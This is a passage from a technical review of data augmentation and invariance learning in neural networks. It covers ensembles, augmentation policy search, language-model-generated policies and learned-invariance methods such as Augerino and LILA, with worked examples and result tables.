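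### Invariance from many networks

A single network trained with augmentation is usually only approximately invariant, but the average of many such networks can come much closer to exact invariance. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved a result of this kind for ensembles, which are sets of networks that start from different random weights and whose outputs are averaged. Their proof required infinitely wide networks and a finite group. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extended the result to networks of any width, to continuous groups such as rotations, and to training on randomly drawn augmented copies of the data.

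The argument pairs each network with a rotated twin. Turning every filter of a digit-reading network A by a quarter turn makes a network B, which gives the same output for a turned digit as A gives for the upright one. If the starting weights come from the usual bell-shaped distribution, B is as likely a starting point as A. The augmented data contain every orientation equally often, so training changes B as it changes A, but with the changes turned (if the augmented copies are chosen at random, this holds for the probabilities and not for each run). After training, the two networks are still twins and equally likely. The average over all possible starting points therefore gives every orientation the same weight and is exactly invariant.

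By this argument, the average over networks is already invariant before training starts. Augmentation preserves the symmetry of the starting weights, and training on upright digits alone would probably destroy it. The architecture must also be able to represent the twin. For example, if a filter's nonzero weights are confined to a lopsided patch of pixels, the turned filter does not fit in that patch.

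Nordenfors and Flinth trained an ensemble of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated MNIST digits. They counted how many of an image's four orientations the ensemble classified the same way as the unrotated image, so a perfectly invariant ensemble scores 4. With symmetric filters, the average score was 3.97 on MNIST and 3.89 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles that none of the networks had trained on. With asymmetric filters, the scores were 3.91 and 3.66, which is closer to invariance than the theorem can explain. Nordenfors and Flinth say the symmetric filters scored below 4 mainly because the ensemble was finite.

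Training 1,000 networks just to get invariance to four quarter turns makes little sense, because group averaging achieves it exactly with four runs of one network. The result is more useful to people who already train ensembles for accuracy, since they can expect approximate invariance without extra computation. For large groups, the guarantee is also limited to the transformations used in training. An ensemble trained on the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself has no guarantee for the rotations in between.

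### Averaging the weights of one network

In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (August 2026) examine a substitute that takes less computation. They train one network on augmented data until it converges, continue training for some further passes, and average the weights recorded at the end of each of those passes. The result is a single network that runs at normal speed.

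Averaging the weights helps because each training step uses only a few examples, so late in training the weights jitter around a good solution. If that solution is invariant, part of the jitter breaks the symmetry, and averaging cancels much of that part. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the architecture, a long average reduces the symmetry-breaking part of the loss by a larger factor than the loss as a whole. The theorem applies to very wide networks that are already close to an invariant solution. For quarter turns, the guaranteed advantage is at most a factor of 4/3, and it shrinks toward 1 as the symmetry group grows.

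The table shows some of their results for quarter turns. Consistency is the share of an image's four orientations that receive its most common answer, averaged over images.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 94.6% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional (WideResNet), CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 74.9% | 87.9% | 96.1% |
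| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 61.6% | 76.3% | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Graph network, ImageNet-100 | 72.4% | 72.2% | 91.1% | 93.0% |

Averaging raised consistency for every network and dataset that Huang and colleagues tried, including three sets of molecules under rotations in three dimensions. Accuracy on the molecules fell in five of nine settings, by amounts comparable to the differences between repeated runs. Huang and colleagues compare each network with itself before averaging, so their results don't show how close a single averaged network comes to a real ensemble. The averaged networks were also not exactly invariant.

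### What the designer gains

The advantages of augmentation over built-in symmetry are mostly practical, and none of these results makes it a better way to get exact symmetry. A group-equivariant network needs special layers for its group, while augmentation with rotations, for example, needs only a function that rotates an image, which any image library provides. The same function works with a convolutional network, a transformer or a future architecture, and it doesn't slow down prediction.

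Augmentation is also easy for the designer to change. Rotating digits by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, or rotating only half of them, means changing one number, and dropping the rotations means deleting a line. An exact built-in symmetry cannot be limited to rotations of up to 15 degrees, and removing it from an architecture means designing another network.

Chen and colleagues also point out that designers can usually describe a symmetry as a way of producing new examples, for instance by shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing and recolouring a photograph. But nobody has a practical formula for the weights that would make a deep network invariant to all of these changes at once.

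Many popular image augmentations aren't strictly symmetries, because they can't be undone. A crop discards the pixels outside the frame, and brightening a photograph can turn several light greys into the same white. Chen and colleagues show that the variance argument still holds without a group, provided the altered examples follow the same distribution as the originals. However, orbits may no longer be defined, so one can't describe augmentation as learning about orbits. The condition on the distribution is also hard for crops to meet, since a close-up of a cat's ear is not a typical photograph of a cat.

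Chen and colleagues put noise in a different category, because adding random noise to pictures can never leave their distribution exactly unchanged, and adding it a second time only makes them noisier. Noise is added for smoothing, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. Covering a random square of the picture with grey has a similar purpose.

Mixing two images is even further from invariance. A method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2017 blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Because the label changes with the input, the network is trained to change its output linearly between examples rather than to ignore the differences between them. There is no obvious way to build this preference into symmetric layers, but augmentation can add it in a few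 lines of code.

### How much of the gain comes from invariance

The breadth of data augmentation makes its successes harder to interpret. If invariance were the only benefit, a network with the same invariance built in should gain as much. Duan and Montúfar cite Geiping and colleagues (2023), who suggest that augmentation that promotes an invariance can help more than enforcing the invariance alone, particularly with small and medium-sized datasets.

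One likely reason is that, with random alterations, a network almost never trains on exactly the same picture twice, which makes the training set harder to memorize. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Hernández-García and König (2018) that augmentation can sometimes replace weight decay, which is a standard way to prevent memorization and involves no symmetry. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) review other explanations of the same kind in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, for example that augmentation steers training toward solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect.

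The results on molecules are consistent with this, because weight averaging made those networks more invariant but not reliably more accurate. Bouchacourt and colleagues also found that standard augmentations did little to make image classifiers invariant. Higher accuracy after augmentation is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a symmetry, so experimenters have to measure invariance separately.

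Rotated copies make no difference to a network that is exactly invariant to rotation, but such a network can still benefit from crops, colour changes and mixed images. A fair comparison with an ordinary network would therefore use these augmentations for both and rotated copies only for the ordinary one. Some self-supervised training has succeeded without hand-specified augmentations, which raises the separate question of whether large models need them at all.

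### When the symmetry is only approximate

The variance argument assumes that the transformed examples are as good as real ones. If they are slightly wrong, averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias. Suppose a program estimates the typical brightness of the left and right halves of a face from photographs. The noise in each measurement has variance 1, and because of the lighting, the true values for the two halves differ by 0.2. The designer assumes they are equal and adds a mirror image of every photograph. With n photographs, this cuts the variance of each estimate from 1/n to 1/(2n) but shifts each estimate by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to its expected squared error.

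| Photographs | Error without mirroring | Error with mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Mirroring helps with ten photographs and hurts with 500. More data reduce the variance in both columns but leave the bias unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the bias depends on the distance between the distributions of the data and its transformed copies. In their small experiment on CIFAR-10, flips and crops helped more when the network had only half the training data. This agrees with the trade-off, but the benefit would also shrink with more data under a perfect symmetry, because there would be less variance to remove. Augmentation may also help some classes of image and harm others, which an average can hide.

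Bouyahia and colleagues study how strong the alterations should be. They bound the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data by the sum of three terms: how far the augmented data differ from the original data, how much the trained model depends on the particular examples it received, and how sensitive it is to the particular transformations drawn. All three are tied to the largest distance any transformation can move an input, which they call the group diameter. A small diameter keeps the augmented data realistic, but the model can still depend heavily on individual examples. A large diameter weakens that dependence but increases the other two terms.

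In their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing, the bound followed the measured gap as they varied small rotations and shifts. The bound explains the common experience that mild augmentation helps and aggressive augmentation hurts. But it is only an upper bound, so the angle that minimizes it may not minimize the error. Designers therefore still find the right strength by training several networks and comparing them on held-out data, a step that automatic search takes over.

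## The case for searching for an augmentation policy

Search methods automate the work of training several networks to find the right strength for an alteration, and they also choose which alterations to use. People still list the possible operations and strengths, and an algorithm keeps the combinations that give the highest accuracy on held-out images. The result is an augmentation policy, which specifies what to do to an image, how strongly and how often.

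The main argument for searching is that different datasets need different augmentations, and people tend to choose them by habit. Mirroring images helps a network classify photographs but not digits. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *AutoAugment* that the standard augmentation for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had hardly changed since 2012.

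### AutoAugment

AutoAugment's menu has 16 operations, such as rotating, shearing or brightening an image and inverting its colours. Each operation has 10 possible strengths and 11 possible probabilities, which makes 16 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 settings. A sub-policy consists of two operations in a fixed order, for example a horizontal shear of strength 7 with probability 0.9, followed by an inversion with probability 0.8. There are 1,760² ≈ 3.1 million sub-policies. A policy has five of them, and the training program picks one at random for each image, so the number of policies is

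(16 × 10 × 11)^10 ≈ 2.9 × 10³²

The order of the five sub-policies makes no difference, but about 2 × 10³⁰ policies remain after allowing for that.

To search this space, a second network called the controller proposes a policy. The program trains a small image classifier with that policy, measures its accuracy on held-out images, and adjusts the controller to propose successful policies more often. Cubuk and colleagues tested about 15,000 policies for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 this took 5,000 hours on one graphics processor, more than half a year, even though they used a proxy task, a reduced version of the problem in which each classifier trained on at most 4,000 of the 50,000 images.

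The policies beat the best hand-made augmentation. A Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, misclassified 3.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images after training with flips and crops. Adding Cutout, which blanks out a random square, reduced this to 3.1%, and adding the searched policy as well reduced it to 2.6%. The policies also differed between datasets. Those for CIFAR-10 mostly changed colours, while those for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, favoured shears, rotations and inversions. These suit house numbers, which often appear at a slant and can still be read when their colours are inverted.

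Searching looked most valuable on a subset of 1,000 house numbers. Cutout, which had helped on CIFAR-10, raised the error on this subset from 13.2% to 32.5%, while the searched policy cut it to 8.2%.

Cubuk and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 policies drawn at random from the same set of options. Their average error was 3.1%, the same as with Cutout alone, so the search seemed to account for the remaining improvement of half a percentage point.

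### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

A year later, largely the same team found in *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) that almost none of this searching was necessary. They kept a menu of 14 operations and reduced the policy to two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program draws N operations with equal probability and applies each at strength M. About a hundred combinations of N and M cover the useful range, and a designer can test a few of them on the real task. The team tried five for CIFAR-10.

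*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the last two numbers that needed tuning. It applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength. Müller and Hutter collected the test accuracies in the table for a Wide-ResNet on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Policies to choose from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | none | 97.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
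| AutoAugment | about 10³² | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | about 10² | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | none | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

The figures for AutoAugment and RandAugment come from their developers' own training runs, so small differences may reflect the training setup. Müller and Hutter therefore compared RandAugment and TrivialAugment directly, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. They trained the network with all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two numbers, then retrained it with the combination that did best on held-out images. RandAugment reached 96.4% accuracy after these 91 runs, and TrivialAugment reached 96.6% with a single run.

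### Why the proxy task misled

AutoAugment chose its augmentation strengths on a proxy task, a small network trained on a few thousand images. In the RandAugment study, Cubuk and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets of seven widths, and one of them on eight different amounts of CIFAR-10 data, over a range of strengths. The best strength rose steadily with network width and with the number of images. A policy from the proxy task is therefore likely to be too weak for the full task, and its strengths stay fixed when the network grows.

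The results on ImageNet fit this explanation. On a ResNet-50, AutoAugment and RandAugment both reached 77.6%. On the much larger EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment improved on standard augmentation only from 84.0% to 84.4%, while RandAugment, with its strength tuned for that network, reached 85.0%.

It makes sense that a larger network would need stronger alterations, since it can memorize more. It is more surprising that a larger dataset would too, because in the earlier face-brightness example mirroring became less useful as the number of photographs grew. Cubuk and colleagues hypothesize that strong distortions leave too little signal in a small dataset.

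### What the menu already contains

If choosing at random works as well as searching, most of the useful knowledge must have been in the menu. Müller and Hutter's experiments support this fairly directly. With AutoAugment's menu and the same training program, the searched policy reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and a uniformly random choice reached 97.55%. Changing the menu had a larger effect. When they widened the ranges of strengths, for example by raising the maximum rotation from 30 to 135 degrees, TrivialAugment's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.5% to 84.3%.

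The knowledge in the menu is coarse, though. It is mostly a general sense of what one can do to a photograph without making it unrecognizable. Müller and Hutter could drop four of the 14 operations at random with little loss of accuracy. Adding blurring, smoothing and both kinds of flip to AutoAugment's menu lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on house numbers. The AutoAugment team took every suitable function in PIL, a popular image library, and added Cutout and a method that blends pairs of images, rather than selecting operations for these datasets.

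Choosing augmentations at random also limits the harm from badly chosen ones. TrivialAugment did no worse on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, when its rotation range was widened to 135 degrees, even though rotations that large should make 6s and 9s hard to tell apart. It rotates only one image in 14, and about a third of those by more than 90 degrees, so only about one image in 43 is rotated by more than 90 degrees.

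A searched policy is also poor evidence of a task's symmetries, because the search rewards accuracy, not invariance. For example, AutoAugment often used inversion on the house numbers in SVHN, but TrivialAugment did equally well there with a set of augmentations that excluded it (98.05% against 98.04%).

### Letting training decide how much to augment

Some methods adjust the policy while the network trains. Adversarial AutoAugment, for example, rewards a controller for finding the alterations that the network currently handles worst. When Blaas, Suau and colleagues examined it in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021), it was the only method that had clearly beaten RandAugment. They replaced the controller with an exhaustive search that did find the hardest alteration. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell 1.1 points below the baseline, whereas random alterations raised it by 0.5. The exhaustive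 search chose the same three operations more than half the time, while the original controller had sampled almost evenly. Blaas and colleagues conjecture that the original method succeeded because its controller was close to random. Müller and Hutter's results are consistent with this, since TrivialAugment matched Adversarial AutoAugment when both trained on eight altered copies of each batch.

Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, take a different approach. The designer names the transformations, and training decides how much to apply them. Instead of minimizing the loss on altered images, the method minimizes the loss on the original images subject to the condition that the loss on altered ones stays below a limit ε. In practice the program minimizes

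original loss + γ (altered loss − ε)

and updates γ as it goes. It raises γ when the altered loss is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the loss is below. For a fixed γ this is the same as ordinary augmentation with a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the examples altered, which is none at γ = 0, half at γ = 1 and three quarters at γ = 3. In most of their runs γ rose until the network met the condition and then fell towards the end of training.

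The method also favours difficult alterations, but does not go to the extreme that Blaas and colleagues tested. For each image, the program draws a random alteration and then proposes a second one. If the second gives a higher loss, the program switches to it. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the new loss to the old. With only a couple of such steps, the choice stays fairly close to uniform.

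With the wider strength ranges, this gave 97.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.5% and 84.3% for TrivialAugment on the same network. On house numbers it was slightly worse (98.0% against 98.1%). The designer no longer specifies how often to augment but still has to set ε. Hounie and colleagues set it by testing eight values with three-fold cross-validation, which took 24 training runs. Methods that infer the range of an invariance from the training data alone try to avoid this cross-validation.

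In *Ctrl-A*, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) adjust the strength of each operation separately. At intervals during training, the program applies an operation to the held-out images at increasing strength and records how far accuracy falls. If the current threshold is 0.9, for example, and rotations of 40 degrees reduce accuracy to 90% of its normal value, the next phase of training uses rotations of up to 40 degrees. The program moves the threshold to keep the training loss at a chosen multiple of the validation loss. An operation that damages accuracy quickly therefore stays mild, without anyone having to set its range. They report competitive accuracy with about as much computation as TrivialAugment.

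Other recent methods choose augmentations for each image individually. *ActiveAugment* (2026) scores several altered versions of an image by how informative the network's predictions on them are and how far they shift the network's internal representation, then selects among them.

### Where nobody has a good menu

Christensen and colleagues found that a common way of training Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 can mask differences between augmentation methods. The near-ties in the table may therefore partly reflect an insensitive benchmark, which would weaken the case against searching.

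A broader objection is that photographs are the easy case. Most people know roughly which changes leave a dog recognizable in a photograph, but few have comparable intuitions about a recording of brain activity. If only three of the 14 operations on a menu were harmless, random choice would damage 11 of every 14 examples on average, and a search that found the three would help a great deal. This seems right in principle, but the gain depends on the menu containing some harmless operations and the designer having enough labelled data to identify them. Designers working with medical recordings often don't have enough. For molecules, designers already know that rotations and shifts are safe, but swapping one atom for another can change the property the model has to predict.

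The RandAugment and TrivialAugment experiments concern images, so they don't settle whether searching for a policy is useful in general. The RandAugment team left speech and audio to future work and said they wanted to understand when a task needs a separate search. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment needs tuning even for object detection, where a network must also locate the objects. But the tuning need not take much computation. On a standard detection benchmark, RandAugment came within 0.3 points of AutoAugment after trying six settings, whereas AutoAugment's search took about 15,000 processor-hours.

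*Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with riskier operations. These include image generators that redraw a photograph from its outlines, depth or colours, and one that shows the object from 15 degrees to the side. They add more variety than a crop but can easily erase the details that distinguish two breeds of dog. An evolutionary algorithm built small decision trees from these operations, with ordinary augmentation as another option, for tasks with five classes and one, two or five images per class.

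With a ResNet-50, the evolved trees beat randomly built ones in 15 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than the spread between repeated runs. Searching therefore seems to help somewhat more here than it did with ordinary operations. The results against older methods were mixed. With two images per class, the evolved trees reached 85.2% on dog breeds, compared with 82.2% for AutoAugment's ready-made ImageNet policy, but they reached 73.7% on flowers, where AutoAugment's policy reached 86.6%.

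### Policies written by language models

A language model can write an augmentation program directly, without choosing from a fixed set of options. Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (January 2026) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (November 2026) extended it to three datasets and two language models in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*. As a baseline, they generated 6,000 random combinations of standard operations per dataset. They then had each language model write ten programs before fine-tuning and 270 after. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of programs in which the second had scored higher. They scored every program by training a classifier for one pass through the data, then retrained the best from each source for 20 passes.

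| Dataset | Best of 6,000 random combinations | Best from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | 93.9% | 95.9% |

The winning program for CIFAR-100 was one of only ten that an unmodified model wrote. The November study also found another misleading proxy, the score after one pass. On house numbers, this score predicted accuracy after 20 passes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the correlation was about zero with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

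Augmentation slows learning at first but improves accuracy later, so a very short test favours programs that barely alter the images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without augmentation reached 58.3% accuracy after one pass through the data, compared with 46.7% for one trained with TrivialAugment. After 20 passes, the network without augmentation was behind, at 76.6% to 80.4%. In the January study, the best of the random combinations included posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. In RandAugment's tests, which used full training runs, posterizing had ranked as the most harmful operation in the set. The January study compared all its programs by one-pass scores with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, so its results are weak evidence of final accuracy.

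The same flaw makes the November comparison hard to interpret. Picking the highest of 6,000 unreliable scores tends to select programs that the score overrates, much more than picking the best of ten does. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that the random combinations may have lost for this reason rather than because the language models wrote better programs. Image size may also have contributed. The random combinations all resized images to 64 pixels a side, while the fine-tuning examples included programs that enlarged them to 256, which can raise accuracy without any augmentation. Each accuracy comes from a single run of 20 passes, a tenth of the usual length for these datasets. A fairer test would retrain a random handful of the 6,000 combinations and compare them with the language models' programs, but Shrestha and colleagues did not run it.

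## The case for inferring the invariance from the training data

Policy search needs held-out labels and often many training runs. Some researchers try to avoid both by learning the invariance together with the weights in a single run on the training set.

Minimizing the training loss doesn't favor an invariance, because an invariance is a constraint, and a constrained model can't fit the training examples better than the same model without the constraint. In the building with fifty thermometers, a model with fifty free weights never has a higher training error than one that gives equal weights to the five thermometers in each room, because it can use the forty extra weights to fit noise. Large networks often reach almost zero training loss with or without an invariance, so the loss can't be used to choose between the two versions. A method that learns invariances from the training data therefore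 needs an additional criterion that favors them.

### A reward for a wider range

Augerino, which Benton and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a reward. The designer names a family of transformations, such as rotations by an angle between −θ and θ, and the model averages its output over that range:

f̄(x) = average of f(x rotated by φ), with φ uniform between −θ and θ

The limit θ is a trainable number. To find out how the loss changes with θ, the program draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 and rotates the image by εθ. The angle is then a smooth function of θ, so the gradient computation that adjusts the weights can adjust θ as well. Training minimizes

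average loss on the rotated examples − λθ²

where λ sets the size of the reward for a wider range. At prediction time, the program averages the outputs for several random rotations from the learned range.

The reward makes θ grow as long as the extra rotations don't raise the loss. Suppose the digits are upright and all ten are equally common, and assume for now that an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9. A 6 turned by 100 degrees looks exactly like a 9 turned by 80 degrees the other way. The two angles in such a pair add up to 180, so no pair can occur while θ is below 90. Beyond 90, a share 2 − 180/θ of the 6s have a matching 9, and the same share of the 9s have a matching 6. A network does best on such a picture by giving each label a probability of one half, at a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The 6s and 9s together are a fifth of the digits, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.139 × (2 − 180/θ).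 The last two columns of the table subtract the reward, with θ in radians.

| θ | Ambiguous 6s and 9s | Lowest loss | Loss minus reward, λ = 0.01 | Loss minus reward, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0% | 0 | −0.006 | −0.031 |
| 90° | 0% | 0 | −0.025 | −0.123 |
| 100° | 20% | 0.028 | −0.003 | −0.125 |
| 120° | 50% | 0.069 | 0.025 | −0.150 |
| 180° | 100% | 0.139 | 0.040 | −0.355 |

With λ = 0.01, the total is lowest at 90 degrees, so θ settles there. With λ = 0.05, the total rises only slightly just past 90 degrees and then keeps falling, so θ would probably keep increasing to 180 degrees, because two digits out of ten are too few to stop it.

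Benton and colleagues argue that the choice of λ is largely unimportant, because the loss is flat inside the true range and rises sharply outside it. This held in their main test, which used pictures of two video-game characters. Each picture was within 45 degrees of upright or of upside down, and the label gave both the character and which way up it was. An extra rotation of more than 45 degrees could therefore change the correct label of a picture from any class. The learned range came out close to 45 degrees for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1, whether it started too wide or too narrow.

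On rotated MNIST, Augerino learned the full range of rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. On photographs of faces labelled with their angle of rotation, the learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.17 degrees.

The 98.9% accuracy shows that the worked example is too simple for real handwriting. If upside-down 6s were identical to 9s, no classifier could exceed 90% on digits at every angle, since it would get half of all 6s and 9s wrong. The result supports the view of Lawrence and colleagues that a classifier can tell the two digits apart. On real digits the loss may therefore rise very little at 90 degrees, and θ may go well past the angle at which a human reader starts to see a 9. All classes also share a single θ, so if the 6s and 9s do limit it, the limit applies to the 0s too.

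A model with θ = 45 degrees is only approximately invariant to rotations of up to 45 degrees, because those rotations aren't a group. Its output for an upright digit averages over angles from −45 to 45 degrees, but its output for the same digit turned by 30 degrees averages over −15 to 75 degrees. The two outputs agree only if the network gives the same answer over all of those angles. According to Benton and colleagues, training usually brings the network close to this.

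Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, dispute the claim that λ hardly matters. They trained Augerino on partially rotated digits with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. It struggled to learn the partial range, and the result depended on λ. Choosing λ properly takes a validation set, which Augerino was meant to make unnecessary. They also point out that the reward works only if a larger number means more invariance. If the same range is described by 1/θ instead of θ, rewarding large values narrows it, and Augerino failed when they made this change.

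### Choosing by marginal likelihood

Immer and colleagues replace the reward with a quantity from Bayesian statistics. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a class of models gives to the observed labels before anyone has fitted the weights:

p(D | θ) = ∫ p(D | w, θ) p(w) dw

Here D is the training data, w the weights, and p(w) the distribution of weights that the designer assumes in advance.

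In the earlier example, each of the four pictures of a 7 in its quarter-turn positions has ten possible labels, so there are 10,000 ways to label the set. A class of models that treats every labelling as equally likely gives each one a probability of 1/10,000. An invariant class must give all four pictures the same label, so it spreads its probability over only ten labellings, at 1/10 each. If all four are labelled 7, both classes contain a model that fits the data perfectly, so the training loss can't separate them, but the marginal likelihood is 1,000 times higher for the invariant class. If the upside-down picture had a different label, the invariant class would give the data zero probability.

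The marginal likelihood can replace a validation set because it measures how well a model class predicts each training label from the earlier ones. It equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The invariant class gives the first label probability 1/10 and each of the other three probability 1, while the unconstrained class gives all four labels probability 1/10 each.

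Van der Wilk and colleagues had used the marginal likelihood to learn invariances in 2018, for Gaussian processes, a type of model in which the integral is manageable. For a deep network the integral runs over millions of weights, and nobody can compute it exactly. The Laplace approximation, which dates from the eighteenth century, needs only the trained weights w* and the shape of the loss around them. It treats the logarithm of the integrand as a quadratic near w*, which gives

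log p(D | θ) ≈ log p(D | w*, θ) + log p(w*) − ½ log |H/2π|

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at w*, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move. With a single weight, this is the logarithm of the height of a peak times its width. The last term counts against a model whose weights have to be set very precisely.

For the thermometers the approximation is exact, because the model is linear. Let the readings be uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and let the noise and the assumed distribution of each weight have a variance of 1. With 100 days of data, the forty extra weights raise the log-likelihood by about 20 on average, entirely by fitting noise. They also lower the other two terms by a total of 40 × ½ ln 101 ≈ 92. The symmetric model's log marginal likelihood is therefore higher by more than 70, even though its training error is also higher.

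A deep network needs further approximations. If a layer connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, its block of H has 10¹² entries. Immer and colleagues approximate each such block with a product of two matrices of a million entries each. They also compute the gradient with respect to θ in batches, because computing it all at once would take several terabytes of memory. Their method, LILA, alternates between updating the weights and updating the ranges of six transformations: two shifts, a rotation, two stretches and a shear.

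With a fully connected network on altered versions of MNIST, LILA found the right transformation in each version and roughly the right amount of it, and left the ranges of the other transformations near zero. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet on versions of CIFAR-10.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | No learned invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rotated | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
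| Partially rotated | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| Shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |

On the fully rotated version, LILA needed only a tenth of the training data to match the network without learned invariance. The gains on the original photographs are also large, but they are measured against a network trained without augmentation. LILA reached 92.0% accuracy with a Wide-ResNet, while a Wide-ResNet trained with ordinary flips and crops reached 97.0% in Müller and Hutter's comparison of augmentation methods. The training setups differ, so this comparison is only approximate. One likely reason for the gap is that no combination of LILA's six transformations can produce a mirror image.

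Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the method has found the right symmetry. On the scaled photographs, LILA sometimes learned invariance to shifts instead of scaling. The images in that dataset were scaled equally in both directions, but LILA samples the horizontal and vertical scaling independently, so it could not represent the true symmetry. Immer and colleagues also acknowledge that the accuracy of their approximation is hard to verify. LILA takes longer to train than Augerino, and the computation for both grows in proportion to the number of random transformations they average over.

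### Layers that choose among augmentations

Augerino's six geometric transformations are of little use for a sound or a brain recording. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* extends the approach to any augmentation whose output changes smoothly with its strength. Its network, AugNet, begins with layers that blend several altered versions of the input:

output = Σ w_q T_q(x; μ_q)

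Each T_q is a candidate transformation, such as a rotation or a shear. Its strength μ_q runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w_q add up to 1. These layers randomly transform several copies of the input, an ordinary network processes each copy, and the model averages the outputs. Training adjusts the weights and strengths together with the rest of the network.

Augerino's reward fails in this setting because it depends only on the strengths. In a test, the network put nearly all the weight on a horizontal shift of strength zero, which does nothing, and increased the reward by raising the strengths of the transformations it wasn't using. AugNet therefore rewards the length of the vector of products w_q μ_q.

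This reward also pushes each layer toward a single transformation. Suppose the training loss stays low up to a strength of 0.2 for one candidate and 0.5 for another. An even blend gives the vector (0.1, 0.25), which has a length of 0.27, while putting all the weight on the second gives a length of 0.5. Which transformation is selected depends partly on the scale the designer chooses. A 45-degree rotation has a strength of 0.25 if the designer sets the maximum at 180 degrees and 0.5 if the maximum is 90.

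AugNet was tested on sorting noisy artificial waves into four classes centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz, where each wave could be up to half a hertz off centre. It could choose between shifting the frequency, adding noise and scrambling the phases. It chose the frequency shift and learned a range of half a hertz. This is the right limit because a larger shift could push a wave that is already half a hertz off centre past the midpoint between two classes.

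AugNet also did fairly well on real data. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Augerino, 92.4% for RandAugment and 93.6% for hand-chosen flips and crops. In classifying sleep stages from brain recordings, it beat four of five automatic search methods within 12 hours on a graphics processor, and roughly matched the fifth.

AugNet keeps its averaging at prediction time, so even a very small network becomes almost perfectly invariant, whereas small networks trained on augmented copies remained noticeably less so. The researchers chose λ by grid search in every experiment, and on CIFAR-10 they set aside a fifth of the training images to choose it and to decide when to stop training. This is far less tuning than a policy search needs, but the method doesn't rely on the training set alone.

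### Learning the transformation itself

The methods described so far choose among transformations that someone has already written down. Others learn the transformation itself, usually through its generator, a matrix that describes one small step. Rotating the point (x, y) by a small angle t moves it to about (x − ty, y + tx), so the generator of rotation is the matrix L with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Repeating this step builds up a rotation by any angle t, given by the matrix exponential exp(tL). Augerino, in contrast, uses fixed generators and learns how far to move along each.

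*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) makes the entries of the generators trainable. During training, it draws random multiples of the current generators, exponentiates their sum to get a transformation, and applies it to the input. It then adds the loss on the original examples to the loss on the transformed ones. If a transformation isn't a symmetry of the task, the second loss rises and pushes the generators away from it. Leaving the input unchanged would also keep this loss low, so the method penalizes transformations that barely change the input. It also penalizes generators that duplicate each other.

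They prove that if the labels contain no noise and the network can represent the true function, minimizing the two main losses over the whole data distribution yields only true symmetries. However, a smaller group, even one containing only the identity, satisfies the same condition. Whether the method finds the whole group therefore depends on the extra penalties, which the theorem leaves out, and on how many generators the designer allows.

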